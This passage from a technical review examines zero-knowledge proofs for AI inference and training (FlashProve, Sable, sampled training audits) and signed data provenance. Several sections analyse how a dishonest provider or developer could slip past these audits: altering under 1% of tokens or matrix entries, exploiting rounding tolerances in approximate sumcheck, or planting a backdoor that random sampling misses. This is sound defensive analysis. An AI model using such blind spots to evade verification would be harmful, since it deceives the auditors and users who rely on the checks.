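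Two other systems split a large proof into smaller ones. ZK-DeepSeek, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, combines its proofs recursively, and the user needs only the public commitment to check the result. *NanoZK* keeps a separate proof for each layer and uses hashes to show that each layer starts from the previous layer's output. The auditor has to check every layer, since a provider could cheat in any layer left unchecked.

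These systems were still slow. According to noze's review of published figures, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NanoZK's complete measurements stop at blocks 128 numbers wide. For blocks 768 wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2, NanoZK projects about 68 seconds per block, so one machine proving that model's 12 blocks in turn would take nearly 14 minutes. The review also cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. At that rate, a thousand-token answer would take more than 41 hours to prove.

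In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and declared the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs solved. It tested Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters on a single H100, and reported 53 tokens per second for one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 for a batch of four shorter ones. The proofs were under 8 megabytes and took less than a second to check. These figures would be excellent if confirmed, but Attestable labelled them alpha results. noze found that the company had not named its proof system or released anything outsiders could use to repeat the tests.

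Anthropic released the code of its own prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so a token uses about 17 billion parameters. The prover's work depends on that smaller number. The prover also loads the weights one layer at a time, so one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough.

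*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. For a 1,024-token request, it reports an 18.78-megabyte proof that takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the one previous system to prove Maverick needed 14.3 hours per thousand tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds per thousand.

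The nine seconds are an average over a batch of 24 requests, which takes nearly four minutes to prove. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the speed drops to 17 tokens per second for a single request. A doctor who wants one proof as soon as possible would wait about a minute.

| System | Model | Proving time or speed | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Up to 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes per inference | – | – |
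| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | 22 seconds, on a CPU | – | – |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 to 77 tokens per second, one H100 | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion active) | 17 to 111 tokens per second, one H100 | 18.78 MB | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41 to 65 tokens per second, one RTX PRO 6000 | 135 to 346 MiB | 19 to 40 seconds |

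The proofs timed in the table differ greatly in how much they cover. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks that one token is the model's first choice after the preceding text. At that setting, a strict check of a 100-token answer would take 100 proofs, or about a quarter of an hour of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer in one proof, but uses a looser test.

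FlashProve doesn't check random sampling either. It also doesn't detect when someone has cut an answer short, so the doctor could receive a valid proof with an answer that is missing the warning about the biopsy. Each request is limited to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, which is too short for many patient files. Anthropic has described the work as intermediate progress.

*Sable* covers the whole answer, including the sampling and the stopping rule, and handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals some of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let a client reconstruct the whole model. This makes *Sable* unsuitable in its present form for the hospital's confidential model. Solberg plans to add a zero-knowledge layer but has not yet built it.

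Progress has still been fast. *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM was two years earlier, though it ran on newer hardware. In a talk summarised in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups had been closing the gap between proving and ordinary inference. According to the summary, real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

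### Serving the model that the proof describes

FlashProve and *Sable* both replace the model with an integer version, which does not always choose the same next token as the original. On encyclopedia text, FlashProve's integer model picks a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one test and 9.4% in another. For *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5, the figure is 13.7%.

These differences add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the original model and the integer model would agree on every token of a 200-token answer less than once in a million times. Tokens probably differ less often in a model's own answers, which are more predictable than encyclopedia text. Even so, an honest provider that serves the original model and proves the integer version would fail many strict checks.

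The simplest solution is to serve the integer model. Solberg built a serving engine for this purpose, and the loss of quality seems tolerable. The integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The doctor would be using a slightly different model from the one the developer trained, but the proof would apply to exactly the model the doctor used.

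Song objects that commercial providers have built their services around floating-point arithmetic and many optimisations that they would lose by switching to an integer model. A provider that kept its floating-point model and proved an integer version would also leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden numbers inside the model.

*FlashProve-Next*, which is separate from Anthropic's project, therefore checks the floating-point computation itself. The provider commits to the inputs and outputs of each block, and a hash selects a few hundred blocks and generated tokens. For each selected block, the proof shows that the output is within the rounding error expected for that operation. Every check starts from the committed inputs, so small differences cannot build up from one block to the next.

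At the default setting, this method lets a provider skip almost half of the computation in each answer, or replace almost half of the tokens, with no guarantee that anyone will notice. Song chose the setting to catch providers that save money by replacing the whole model or lowering its precision. It would not protect a patient from someone who changes "malignant" to "benign". Reducing the share that can be altered without guaranteed detection to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much proving work, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters already takes 450 seconds of GPU time.

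### A million answers a day

If the developer's model is as large as Maverick and handles a million requests of 1,024 tokens a day, it processes 1.024 billion tokens daily. An H100 that proves 110 tokens per second can prove 9.5 million a day, so proving every request takes about 108 H100s.

The proofs would fill nearly 19 terabytes a day. If users checked every proof, at 21 seconds each on one processor thread, they would keep about 243 threads busy around the clock. The commitment to the weights would run out after 16 days.

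Pogorelec reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Serving the million requests therefore takes only as much GPU time as 1.1 to 1.5 H100s provide in a day, compared with the 108 GPUs needed for proving, although the model needs several GPUs to hold it.

Proving even a random 1% of the requests takes about one H100, which adds 72 to 94% to the GPU time for serving.

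An auditor rarely needs proofs for as many as 1% of requests. IMMACULATE, an auditing framework for commercial language models, applies the principle behind the spot checks of training steps, using evidence from a small random share of requests. The provider first logs a commitment to every prompt and answer, and an unpredictable random number then determines which requests it must prove. By the same arithmetic, 300 proofs a day give the auditor a 95% chance of catching a provider that swaps the model for 1% of its answers, however many requests it handles. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 can generate 300 proofs in about 45 minutes.

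That calculation assumes that a proof always exposes a swapped model. But FlashProve covers only one token per proof by default, and a cheaper model often produces the same next token as an expensive one. If the two agree 70% of the time, only 30% of the proofs run on swapped answers will expose the swap. The chance of catching the provider with 300 proofs then falls from 95% to 59%, and the auditor needs about 1,000 proofs to get back to 95%.

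Random audits protect customers as a group, but if someone alters a single patient's answer, the chance that one of the 300 proofs covers it is only 0.03%. For answers with serious consequences, letting the user request a proof afterwards makes more sense. The user can keep the prompt, the answer and the nonce and send them back if a dispute arises, so the provider needs to keep only the weights.

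### What happened to the answer

A proof of inference shows that the committed weights give a certain answer to a certain prompt, but not when the answer was generated. After a patient is harmed, a provider could generate a harmless answer, prove that it came from the committed weights, and claim that it was the answer the doctor had received.

A log fills this gap. When the provider sends the answer, it also adds the hash

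H(C_W, x, y, n, r)

to a signed log, where r is a random number that prevents guessing, and gives r to the doctor. She can later reveal the prompt and the answer, and anyone can confirm that the entry existed by the recorded time. Together, the proof and the entry fix the prompt, the model, the answer and the latest time at which somebody could have written it. To show that the request was not older, the nonce can include something recent, such as the newest signed root of the log.

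Ordinary logs are weaker evidence. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, logging is off by default. When a customer turns it on, it records inputs and outputs, but as noze notes, this doesn't show which weights produced the outputs.

The log does not prove that anyone acted on the answer. Suppose the hospital says that a surgeon operated because the model had found a tumour. The log shows only that the answer existed before the operation. To link the answer to the surgeon's decision, the hospital's record system would have to log the decision with the answer's hash, and the surgeon would have to sign the entry. This would prove that the surgeon cited the answer, but not that the surgeon read it carefully or would have decided differently without it.

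Automatic decisions are easier to prove. If the hospital's software refers every patient with a risk score above 0.8, the rule is a computation like any other. The hospital can commit to the rule and prove that

decision = Rule(y),

using the same answer y as in the proof of inference. For a score of 0.83, the only valid decision is a referral. The regulator could check this without seeing the score.

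Unlogged uses are much harder to deal with. An employee could copy the answer into an email to an insurer, and no entry would record it. The hospital could block some actions unless they cite a logged answer. For instance, its pharmacy system could reject prescriptions that don't cite one. But that wouldn't stop someone from copying the text off a screen and using it outside the pharmacy system.

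The provider could also misuse the prompt. Many providers promise customers "zero data retention", but Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that users have no evidence that the software works this way. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests covered by a zero-retention promise. The routing service OpenRouter then removed 125 endpoints from its list of zero-retention endpoints. A proof of inference would not have revealed the problem, because a provider can compute the right answer and still keep a copy of the prompt.

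Secure hardware can restrict who reads the data. In 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs described confidential inference, in which only servers that can prove what software they run can decrypt a user's data. As with other enclaves, users have to trust the hardware. They also need someone to inspect the software and confirm that it deletes the prompts.

### From the answer back to the data

A proof of inference leads from the answer to the weights and no further. As *zkLLMPoT* observes, such proofs check what a provider serves, not how the developer obtained the weights. The proof of training covers that part, and the two proofs meet in the commitment C_W:

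```
 hospital's         proof of               proof of
 signature          training               inference
     |                  |                      |
    C_D  ----------->  C_W  -- prompt x -->  answer y
```

The doctor's software can check the hospital's signature and the proof of training once and store C_W. After that, it only has to check each answer's proof against the stored value. A million answers can share one proof of training, however much computation it took. Namazi and colleagues wanted *ZKPROV* to provide this chain, but it puts the dataset's metadata, the prompt and the answer into one hash without proving either arrow in the diagram.

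Existing systems are not directly compatible. *VeriLoRA*, for example, proves training steps in a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements, while FlashProve works with 64-bit numbers and a different kind of commitment, so the same weights would have two unrelated commitments. Without an additional proof from the developer that both contain the same weights, C_W in the training proof and C_W in the inference proof could belong to different models.

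Rounding complicates this link. FlashProve's test used a 4-bit copy of Maverick, whose weights are far coarser than those that come out of training. Suppose the training proof covers a weight of 498 on a scale of 1,000, and the server stores only multiples of 125. The server would store 500, a difference of 2. The developer can prove, without revealing the weights, that rounding changed none of them by more than half the gap between stored values, which is 62.5 in this example. This proof has to cover billions of weights, but the developer needs to make it only once for each version of the model.

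According to Solberg, a FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, after which the provider has to make a new one. At a million requests a day, that would happen about every 16 days. Unless the provider also proves that the new commitment contains the old weights, it could switch models at each renewal, and all later proofs of inference would still be valid.

Fine-tuning adds another step, because a developer that has trained a LoRA correction usually adds it to the frozen weights before serving the model. If a frozen weight is 0.500 and its correction is −0.002, the server uses 0.498. The linking proof has to cover this addition for every weight. The doctor can then trace an answer through the correction to the hospital's records, but not to the data used to train the frozen weights.

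## Whether training at the largest scale can be proved at a tolerable cost

The proof does not cover the data behind a model's frozen weights unless somebody also proves pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from trillions of words. A large pre-training run can use more than 10,000 GPUs for months and cost around $100 million. The proofs of training described so far covered small networks or single fine-tuning runs, so it is disputed whether they could ever reach this scale.

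### The estimate of 500,000

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) judged that zero-knowledge proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters, and proposed monitoring the hardware instead. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, developers would keep enough records to show how each snapshot arose, and inspectors would track who owns the chips.

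In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimated that a zero-knowledge proof takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the work it covers. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

This number comes from a rough calculation about inference, though people often quote it as the overhead for training. Baker and colleagues combined two measurements for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on an A100 GPU. The proof system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one inference, while ordinary software generated 668 tokens per second. They counted each proof as one token, so the ordinary software would have generated 803 × 668, or about 536,000, tokens in the time zkLLM took to prove one.

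However, a single proof can cover every position in a text at once. If zkLLM's proof covered 2,048 tokens, the same two measurements would give a ratio of about 260. The true ratio is probably higher, because a GPU reads a finished text much faster than it writes a new one. The best direct evidence for training comes from Liao and colleagues, who found that proving a fine-tuning step took roughly 1,000 times as long as running it.

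The overhead figure of 500,000 is probably far too high, but Baker and colleagues' conclusion from it, that proving a whole run is impractical, would hold even at a much lower figure. An overhead of 1,000 would still raise the cost of a $100 million run to $100 billion.

They also objected that existing systems reveal the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the public program for checking a proof of training essentially contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

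### Proving a random sample

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang replied in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that these problems come from how researchers had built their proofs, not from zero-knowledge proofs as such. They designed a system that records the training run and proves randomly chosen parts of it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove randomly chosen training iterations. The new design also samples individual numbers within an iteration.

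It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that combines the Merkle root of the dataset, the Merkle root of the starting weights and the hash of a specification. The specification describes one training step in full, including the layers, the order of additions and the random seed, and it stays secret.
2. The auditor commits to a secret random number, which will later decide what to check.
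3. The auditor picks some records from the dataset, and the developer proves one training step on them. This shows that the specification describes a computation the developer can actually run.
4. During the run, the developer publishes Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer at every step and links them in a hash chain. Network taps hash the traffic between servers, so the developer can't simply invent the roots.
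5. The auditor signs the last hash in the chain and only then reveals the random number.
6. The developer reruns the chosen operations on a GPU and proves that the sampled numbers are correct.

In a replay, the auditor needs the data and the weights. Here the developer does the rerun, and the auditor receives only proofs.

To answer a question about a training step, the developer needs the weights from that step. The design uses Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, as its example. One copy of that model's weights takes up 810 gigabytes. The budget allows for storing the last 100 copies, or 81 terabytes, whereas storing a copy for each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The developer would therefore have to regenerate the weights for older steps from checkpoints. Alternatively, the auditor could finish checking each group of steps before the developer deletes the weights,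 but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that this variant needs its own security analysis.

### Checking a single number

The proofs run on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. A programmer writes an ordinary program, and the zkVM proves each instruction that a simple processor would carry out. This saves designing a new proof for every program, but it is slow. In a zkVM without special support for floating-point numbers, multiplying two of them and adding the result to a sum takes about 1,000 processor cycles.

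Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore keep the training out of the zkVM, which runs only a short checking program that is public and the same for every model. The program reads the secret specification as part of the witness, so the auditor learns the model's rough size and number of layers but not the rest of its architecture. This answers the second objection from Baker and colleagues.

Suppose the auditor picks one entry of a matrix product, and that entry comes from the row (1, 2) and the column (5, 7). The program takes three steps:

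1. It uses Merkle paths to confirm that the row belongs to the committed input and the column to the committed weights.
2. It computes 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, adding in the order that the specification gives.
3. It uses another Merkle path to confirm that the committed output has 19 in that position.

For the second step, the zkVM has a precompile, a ready-made set of equations for one kind of operation. The equations split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and significant digits. These are all whole numbers, so a finite field can represent them exactly.

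The equations also cover the GPU's rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 125 + 3.4 as 128. In tenths, the exact sum is 1,284, which is 128 × 10 + 4. The remainder of 4 is less than half of 10, so 128 is the correctly rounded answer. The proof therefore covers the arithmetic the GPU did, whereas earlier systems proved an integer version of it. These equations are called constraints, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 of them, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

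This precision rules out Freivalds' shortcut for checking a whole matrix product. The two sides of that check add numbers in different orders, so rounding would make even a correct product fail. Checking every entry separately takes too much computation. One typical product in Llama 3.1 has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, each the sum of 16,384 multiplications, so checking every entry takes about 50 trillion constraints. Checking 4,605 random entries takes about 7 billion.

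### What the sample misses

The sampling formula for training steps also applies to the entries of a matrix. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss them all is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰,

so a developer that altered 1% of a matrix would practically never escape.

Much smaller changes usually do escape. If one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of catching the developer is

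1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 0.46%.

The matrix in this example has 33.6 million entries, so one in a million is about 34 entries. To catch these with the same near-certainty, the auditor would need 46 million samples, more than the matrix has entries.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the network taps and the roots for each layer to add protection. But a developer could alter 34 entries and then compute everything else honestly from the altered values. The later layers and the network traffic would all be consistent, so a verifier could catch the change only by checking at least one of those 34 entries. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theorem for changes below 1%, and nobody has established how much harm such small changes could do.

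The auditor also checks only some of the steps, so a developer that alters one or a few will usually go undetected, as with replay.

The design is much stronger against large violations, such as exceeding a limit on computation. The EU AI Act has a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for its stricter rules, and developers currently report their own totals. To hide extra computation, a developer would have to train a larger model, take more steps or use more data:

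- A larger model has weight matrices of the wrong shape, so its Merkle paths don't match the specification.
- Extra steps produce extra network traffic, which the taps count.
- If the developer uses ten times the declared data, 90% of the steps contain undeclared records, and two random checks find one with 99% probability.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of the proofs for such a check at $15,000 to $25,000.

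### The budget

For more general checks, they estimate the following costs for a run of $100 million.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' results repeatable | $1.6 to $8.2 million | Tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5 to $1.5 million | Projection for improved software |
| Proofs for random checks | $326,000 | Estimated constraints and proving speed |
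| Storing recent weights | $50,000 a year | Estimate |

The total is 2 to 10% of the cost of training. Repeatability could add more to this cost than the table shows, because the tests did not split each layer across several GPUs, as large runs usually do. With that arrangement, the repeatable settings reduced the speed of communication between GPUs by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose special software to avoid this slowdown.

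The $326,000 pays for about 10,600 checks. Most of them cover a single operation and cost $12 each, while ten cover a full step and cost $14,000 each. A full-step proof takes seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, assuming each GPU proves a million constraints per second. The paper warns that this speed may be optimistic.

The cost is low mainly because the proofs cover so little of the run. At $14,000 each, full-step proofs for all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, even though each proof only samples the numbers in its step. If a developer alters one layer in 1% of the steps, the 10,600 planned checks together have at most a 62% chance of checking an altered layer.

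The older overhead figure, from Baker and colleagues, is for proving every operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude lower, but this comparison is misleading because their figure is mostly for recording the run so that somebody can prove a small sample later.

The $14,000 estimate also seems far too low for a real training step, because it assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the run covered about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 156 million per step if there were 100,000 steps.

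Batch size makes no difference to many of the checks. But the gradient for each weight is a sum over every token in the batch, so checking one gradient entry would take about 76,000 times as many multiplications. With the same number of samples, a full-step proof would cost roughly $30 million. The auditor could instead check one random group of 2,048 tokens from the step, but would probably miss cheating in the other groups.

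### What the design does not cover yet

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployment-ready proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, but they expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on progress with 13 open problems, including finding a standard way to match network traffic with the numbers in the model.

They consider proving backpropagation, the backward pass of training, the riskiest problem. Others have demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation for models with a million parameters or more, so they are wrong to state in one passage that nobody has. Sun and Zhang proved training steps for a network with 200 million parameters in 2023, and Kaizen did so for one with 10 million in 2024. VeriLoRA proved backward passes through language models with up to 13 billion parameters, although it updated only small corrections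 to their weights.

These systems do not contradict the narrower version of the claim in the list of open problems. Nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, since all three earlier systems use integers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of proving it for a language-model network with at least a million parameters, with gradients that match the GPU's exactly. They say that if this turns out to be fundamentally impossible, the whole protocol will need a new design.

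So far, the design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token to particular sub-networks during the run, so the developer would also have to commit to those routing choices and prove them. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it generated, so the proof would have to cover how the model produced those answers and how the developer scored them. Many leading models now rely on both techniques. The design also doesn't cover runs spread over several data centres.

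The paper names zkLLM as the fastest proving system, but the much faster FlashProve followed five months later.

FlashProve proves only the forward pass, at about 110 tokens per second for a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. That speed allows a rough estimate for proving all of Llama 3.1's training. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, one H100 could prove about 1.5 training tokens per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, the proof would cost about $5.6 billion. The 16,384 GPUs that trained the model would need almost 20 years to produce it.

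That is less than 60 times the cost of a $100 million run, far better than 500,000 times, but still more than any developer would pay. The proof would also cover only an integer copy of the model.

### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a quick way to check floating-point matrix products could cut the main cost of proving by a factor of 10 to 100. By their figures, proofs for all 100,000 steps would then cost $14 million to $140 million instead of $1.4 billion. Such a check would also cover every entry of a matrix, so a developer could no longer rely on the sample missing a few altered entries.

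They see *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) as a starting point. In the usual sumcheck protocol, the verifier tests whether g(0) + g(1) exactly equals the claimed sum. In the new version, the verifier accepts any difference up to a small tolerance. The prover and verifier can both use ordinary floating-point numbers, so the developer doesn't have to convert the model to integers or prove each rounding.

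The tolerance also makes cheating easier. Suppose a sum is really 100 and a dishonest prover claims 106. In the first round, the prover sends a polynomial that is too high by 3 everywhere. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, so the check passes, and the error shrinks from 6 to 3. The prover can halve the error again in every round. After 12 rounds it is about 0.0015, which a verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept. With exact arithmetic, this trick fails because the last check rejects any difference.

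The tolerance therefore has to be much smaller than the errors the verifier is meant to catch. Bitan and colleagues show that the necessary gap can grow exponentially with the product of the number of rounds and the degree of the polynomial. Each extra binary digit halves the rounding error, so the number of extra digits needed grows only in proportion to that product.

Their protocol covers sums, and they left longer computations to later work. In November 2026, Das and colleagues extended it to computations with many layers of additions and multiplications. The verifier works backwards from the output to the input, one layer at a time. The main difficulty is that small errors could build up across layers, so Das and colleagues choose each layer's tolerance so that a large error in the output can still be detected at the input. The prover's work grows only slightly faster than the size of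 the computation.

These results are still far from usable for training. Das and colleagues prove that a certain number of binary digits is sufficient, but that number grows at least in proportion to L × log₂ S, where L is the number of layers and S the number of operations. With 100 layers and 2⁵⁰ operations, this product is 5,000, while the 32-bit numbers that GPUs use for sums have 24 significant binary digits. The actual requirement could be lower, since the proof shows only that this much precision is enough.

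Their zero-knowledge version also requires the two sides to exchange an amount of data nearly proportional to the size of the witness, which would be hundreds of gigabytes or more for a model with 405 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that approximate proofs still lack a suitable polynomial commitment and a way to tell rounding errors from deliberate changes.

Approximate proofs would not remove the largest item in the budget either, which is making results repeatable. The developer would still have to regenerate exactly the numbers it hashed during training.

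Training entirely with 8-bit integers would avoid these difficulties. Integer sums are the same in any order, so Freivalds' check would work and results would be easier to repeat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no developer that has pre-trained a leading model this way. Exact proofs are getting faster. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) describes three techniques that reduce the time and memory needed for sumcheck, especially in zkVMs.

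### Measurements that would decide the question

The easiest experiment is to prove one sampled matrix product on a real GPU. This would replace the estimates of 90 constraints per multiplication and a million constraints per second with measurements. Even with 150 constraints per multiplication and a tenth of the estimated speed, the planned checks would cost about $5.4 million, or about 5% of a $100 million run.

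A proof of a full training step would be more informative if it included the backward pass and a batch of realistic size. It would show whether anyone can prove floating-point gradients at all and how much computation it takes to prove the sums over millions of tokens. Developers would also have to measure how much repeatable arithmetic and hashing slow down training on thousands of GPUs, with layers split between them, instead of on eight.

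Honest developers must also be able to pass the checks. GPUs make roughly one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000. A rerun would not repeat the error, so the developer would fail a check of that step. If each error fell in a different step, up to about 100 of the 10,600 planned checks could fail without any cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list how to distinguish such errors from deliberate changes as an open problem.

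The most important test of the sampling would be to try to plant a backdoor by altering far fewer than 1% of the entries, or only a handful of steps, and then submit the run to the planned checks. If the altered run passed and the backdoor worked, auditors would need many more samples, and the proofs could cost more than the training. Whether the whole run can be proved at a tolerable cost depends mainly on the overhead of a complete training step on a current prover. That overhead would have to fall from the factor of 1,000 that Liao and colleagues measured to about 1 before the proof cost no more than the training.

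## Whether the committed data are what they are said to be

Even if proving a training run took no computation, the proof would start from a Merkle root, which anyone can compute for any data. A developer that has never dealt with the hospital could have a language model invent a million patient records, commit to the file, train on it and prove every step. The proof would verify because it covers only what happened after the commitment.

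Real records can be unsuitable too. The hospital may have licensed them for research only, some patients may have refused consent, or a clerk may have entered benign tumours as malignant. The developer can produce an equally valid proof in all these cases. Because the data stay secret, outsiders also can't spot problems they might have noticed by reading the file, such as 400 patients sharing a birthday. A certificate could therefore give bad data more credibility than they would have had without one.

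Much of the research sets this problem aside. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has already authenticated the dataset, as do four earlier papers on proofs of training that they cite. They leave the matter to outside authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs. That is a reasonable division of labour among cryptographers, but a regulator who receives only the proof of training doesn't know whether the patients in the dataset are real.

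### Signatures from the source

The usual answer is for the source to sign the data before the developer gets them, as the hospital does in *ZKPROV*. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes a proposal by Garg and colleagues that builds these signatures into a proof of fine-tuning. The developer proves that it trained honestly and that it knows valid signatures on the committed inputs. The regulator needs only the hospital's public key.

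If the hospital signs each record separately, the developer can drop every patient who died, and the remaining signatures will still be valid. Signing the root of the whole dataset prevents this, because dropping a record changes the root and invalidates the signature. Checking that one signature inside a proof also takes much less computation than checking a million signatures on individual records.

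Patients can withdraw consent after the hospital has signed. The hospital could publish a signed commitment to a list of withdrawals, and the developer could prove that it used no record that was on the list when training began. If a patient withdrew consent later, the developer would have to retrain the model without that record or remove its influence in some other way.

All of this depends on the hospital keeping its signing key safe and its records accurate. It could also sign records of invented patients for a fee. But a regulator can inspect the hospital's archive without involving the developer, and the hospital has more to lose than an obscure data broker.

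### Cameras that sign, and edits that break the signature

For photographs, the source can be the camera. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group, has specified a signed record, called a manifest, that accompanies a file. It can list who made the image, when, where and with what device, and which other files were used to make it. A hash ties the manifest to the exact pixels. Creators can also set a flag that permits or forbids AI training, so a developer could in principle prove that every image in its dataset is flagged as permitting training.

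Any edit to a signed image, including cropping or resizing, changes its hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the verifier has to trust the software, and an attacker who takes over the software can sign anything. This is a serious obstacle for training data, because developers normally resize images and convert them to another format before training, so the model almost never receives the pixels the camera signed.

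A zero-knowledge proof can bridge the gap. If I is the original image, σ the camera's signature and J the edited image, the developer proves that it knows I and σ such that

- σ is a valid signature on H(I), and
- J = Edit(I), where Edit is a permitted operation.

The original stays secret, so a newspaper could blur a bystander's face and still prove that the rest came from a camera. The first system of this kind, PhotoProof, needed about five minutes to prove an edit to an image of 128 by 128 pixels. *ZK-IMG* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) made such proofs about 100 times faster and extended them to high-definition images. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) addresses the memory use of an earlier system, VerITAS, which needed up to 120 gigabytes. In both VerITAS and *HyperVerITAS*, the verifier has to trust the camera but not the editing software.

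Earlier work did not cover compression. The JPEG format divides an image into small blocks, converts each into a set of frequencies and rounds them coarsely. If a frequency has the value 37 and the rounding step is 10, the file stores 4, and anyone who opens it gets 40. This changes the pixels slightly, so the camera's signature no longer matches the image. *ZK-JPEG* (Dittmer, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in September, proves that a JPEG file is the correct compression of a secret, committed image, and it can include other edits in the same proof with little overhead. Its type of proof normally convinces only the verifier who takes part, so it suits a regulator better than the general public.

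In *Verifiable Compression of Images*, Zhang, Zhou and Bünz (2026) report that proving the compression of a signed 1080p image took 47 seconds on consumer hardware, or 2 seconds with a faster method. VerITAS took 227 seconds on the same hardware for a simple resize. The faster method would require C2PA to replace its hash with a polynomial commitment. Even the 47-second result is for an image hashed with Poseidon, a hash function designed for proof systems, while C2PA uses the SHA-2 family. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one step of SHA-256 takes about 100 times as many constraints as one step of a Poseidon-type hash, so proofs for photographs from today's cameras would take longer.

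At 47 seconds per image, a million training images would take about 18 months on one machine, or 23 days at 2 seconds per image. The work is easy to split among machines, so the larger difficulty is that most existing images have no signature to start from. Even a signed image shows only what the sensor recorded, which could be a fake displayed on a good screen.

Methods for other kinds of data are less developed. The *Framework* describes a similar method for sound recordings, but microphones that sign what they record were not yet on sale in 2025, so the researchers simulated them with signing keys from a blockchain.

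### Pages fetched from a website

Language models learn largely from web text, which websites rarely sign. When a browser opens a secure connection, the site proves its identity with a certificate, but the site and the browser then protect the text with secret keys they both hold. A developer with those keys could encrypt a made-up page and present the result as a recording of its visit.

A family of protocols often called zkTLS (TLS is the encryption standard behind secure websites) prevents this by adding a third party, the notary. One version works like this:

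1. The developer and the notary each hold part of the keys, so the developer can't forge a message from the site alone.
2. The developer receives the encrypted page and commits to it.
3. The notary releases its part of the keys, and the developer reads the page.
4. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the page contains a certain passage, or that it matches a certain record in the dataset.

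In another version, the notary relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, and the developer later proves what the decrypted copy contains. In both versions, a developer that colludes with the notary can forge pages. The notary must also take part during the download, so these protocols can't authenticate the huge collections of web text that developers have already gathered. Nor do they establish who owns the text, since a novel downloaded from a pirate site passes the check as easily as one downloaded from the publisher's site.

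| Method | What it establishes | Whom the verifier still trusts |
|---|---|---|
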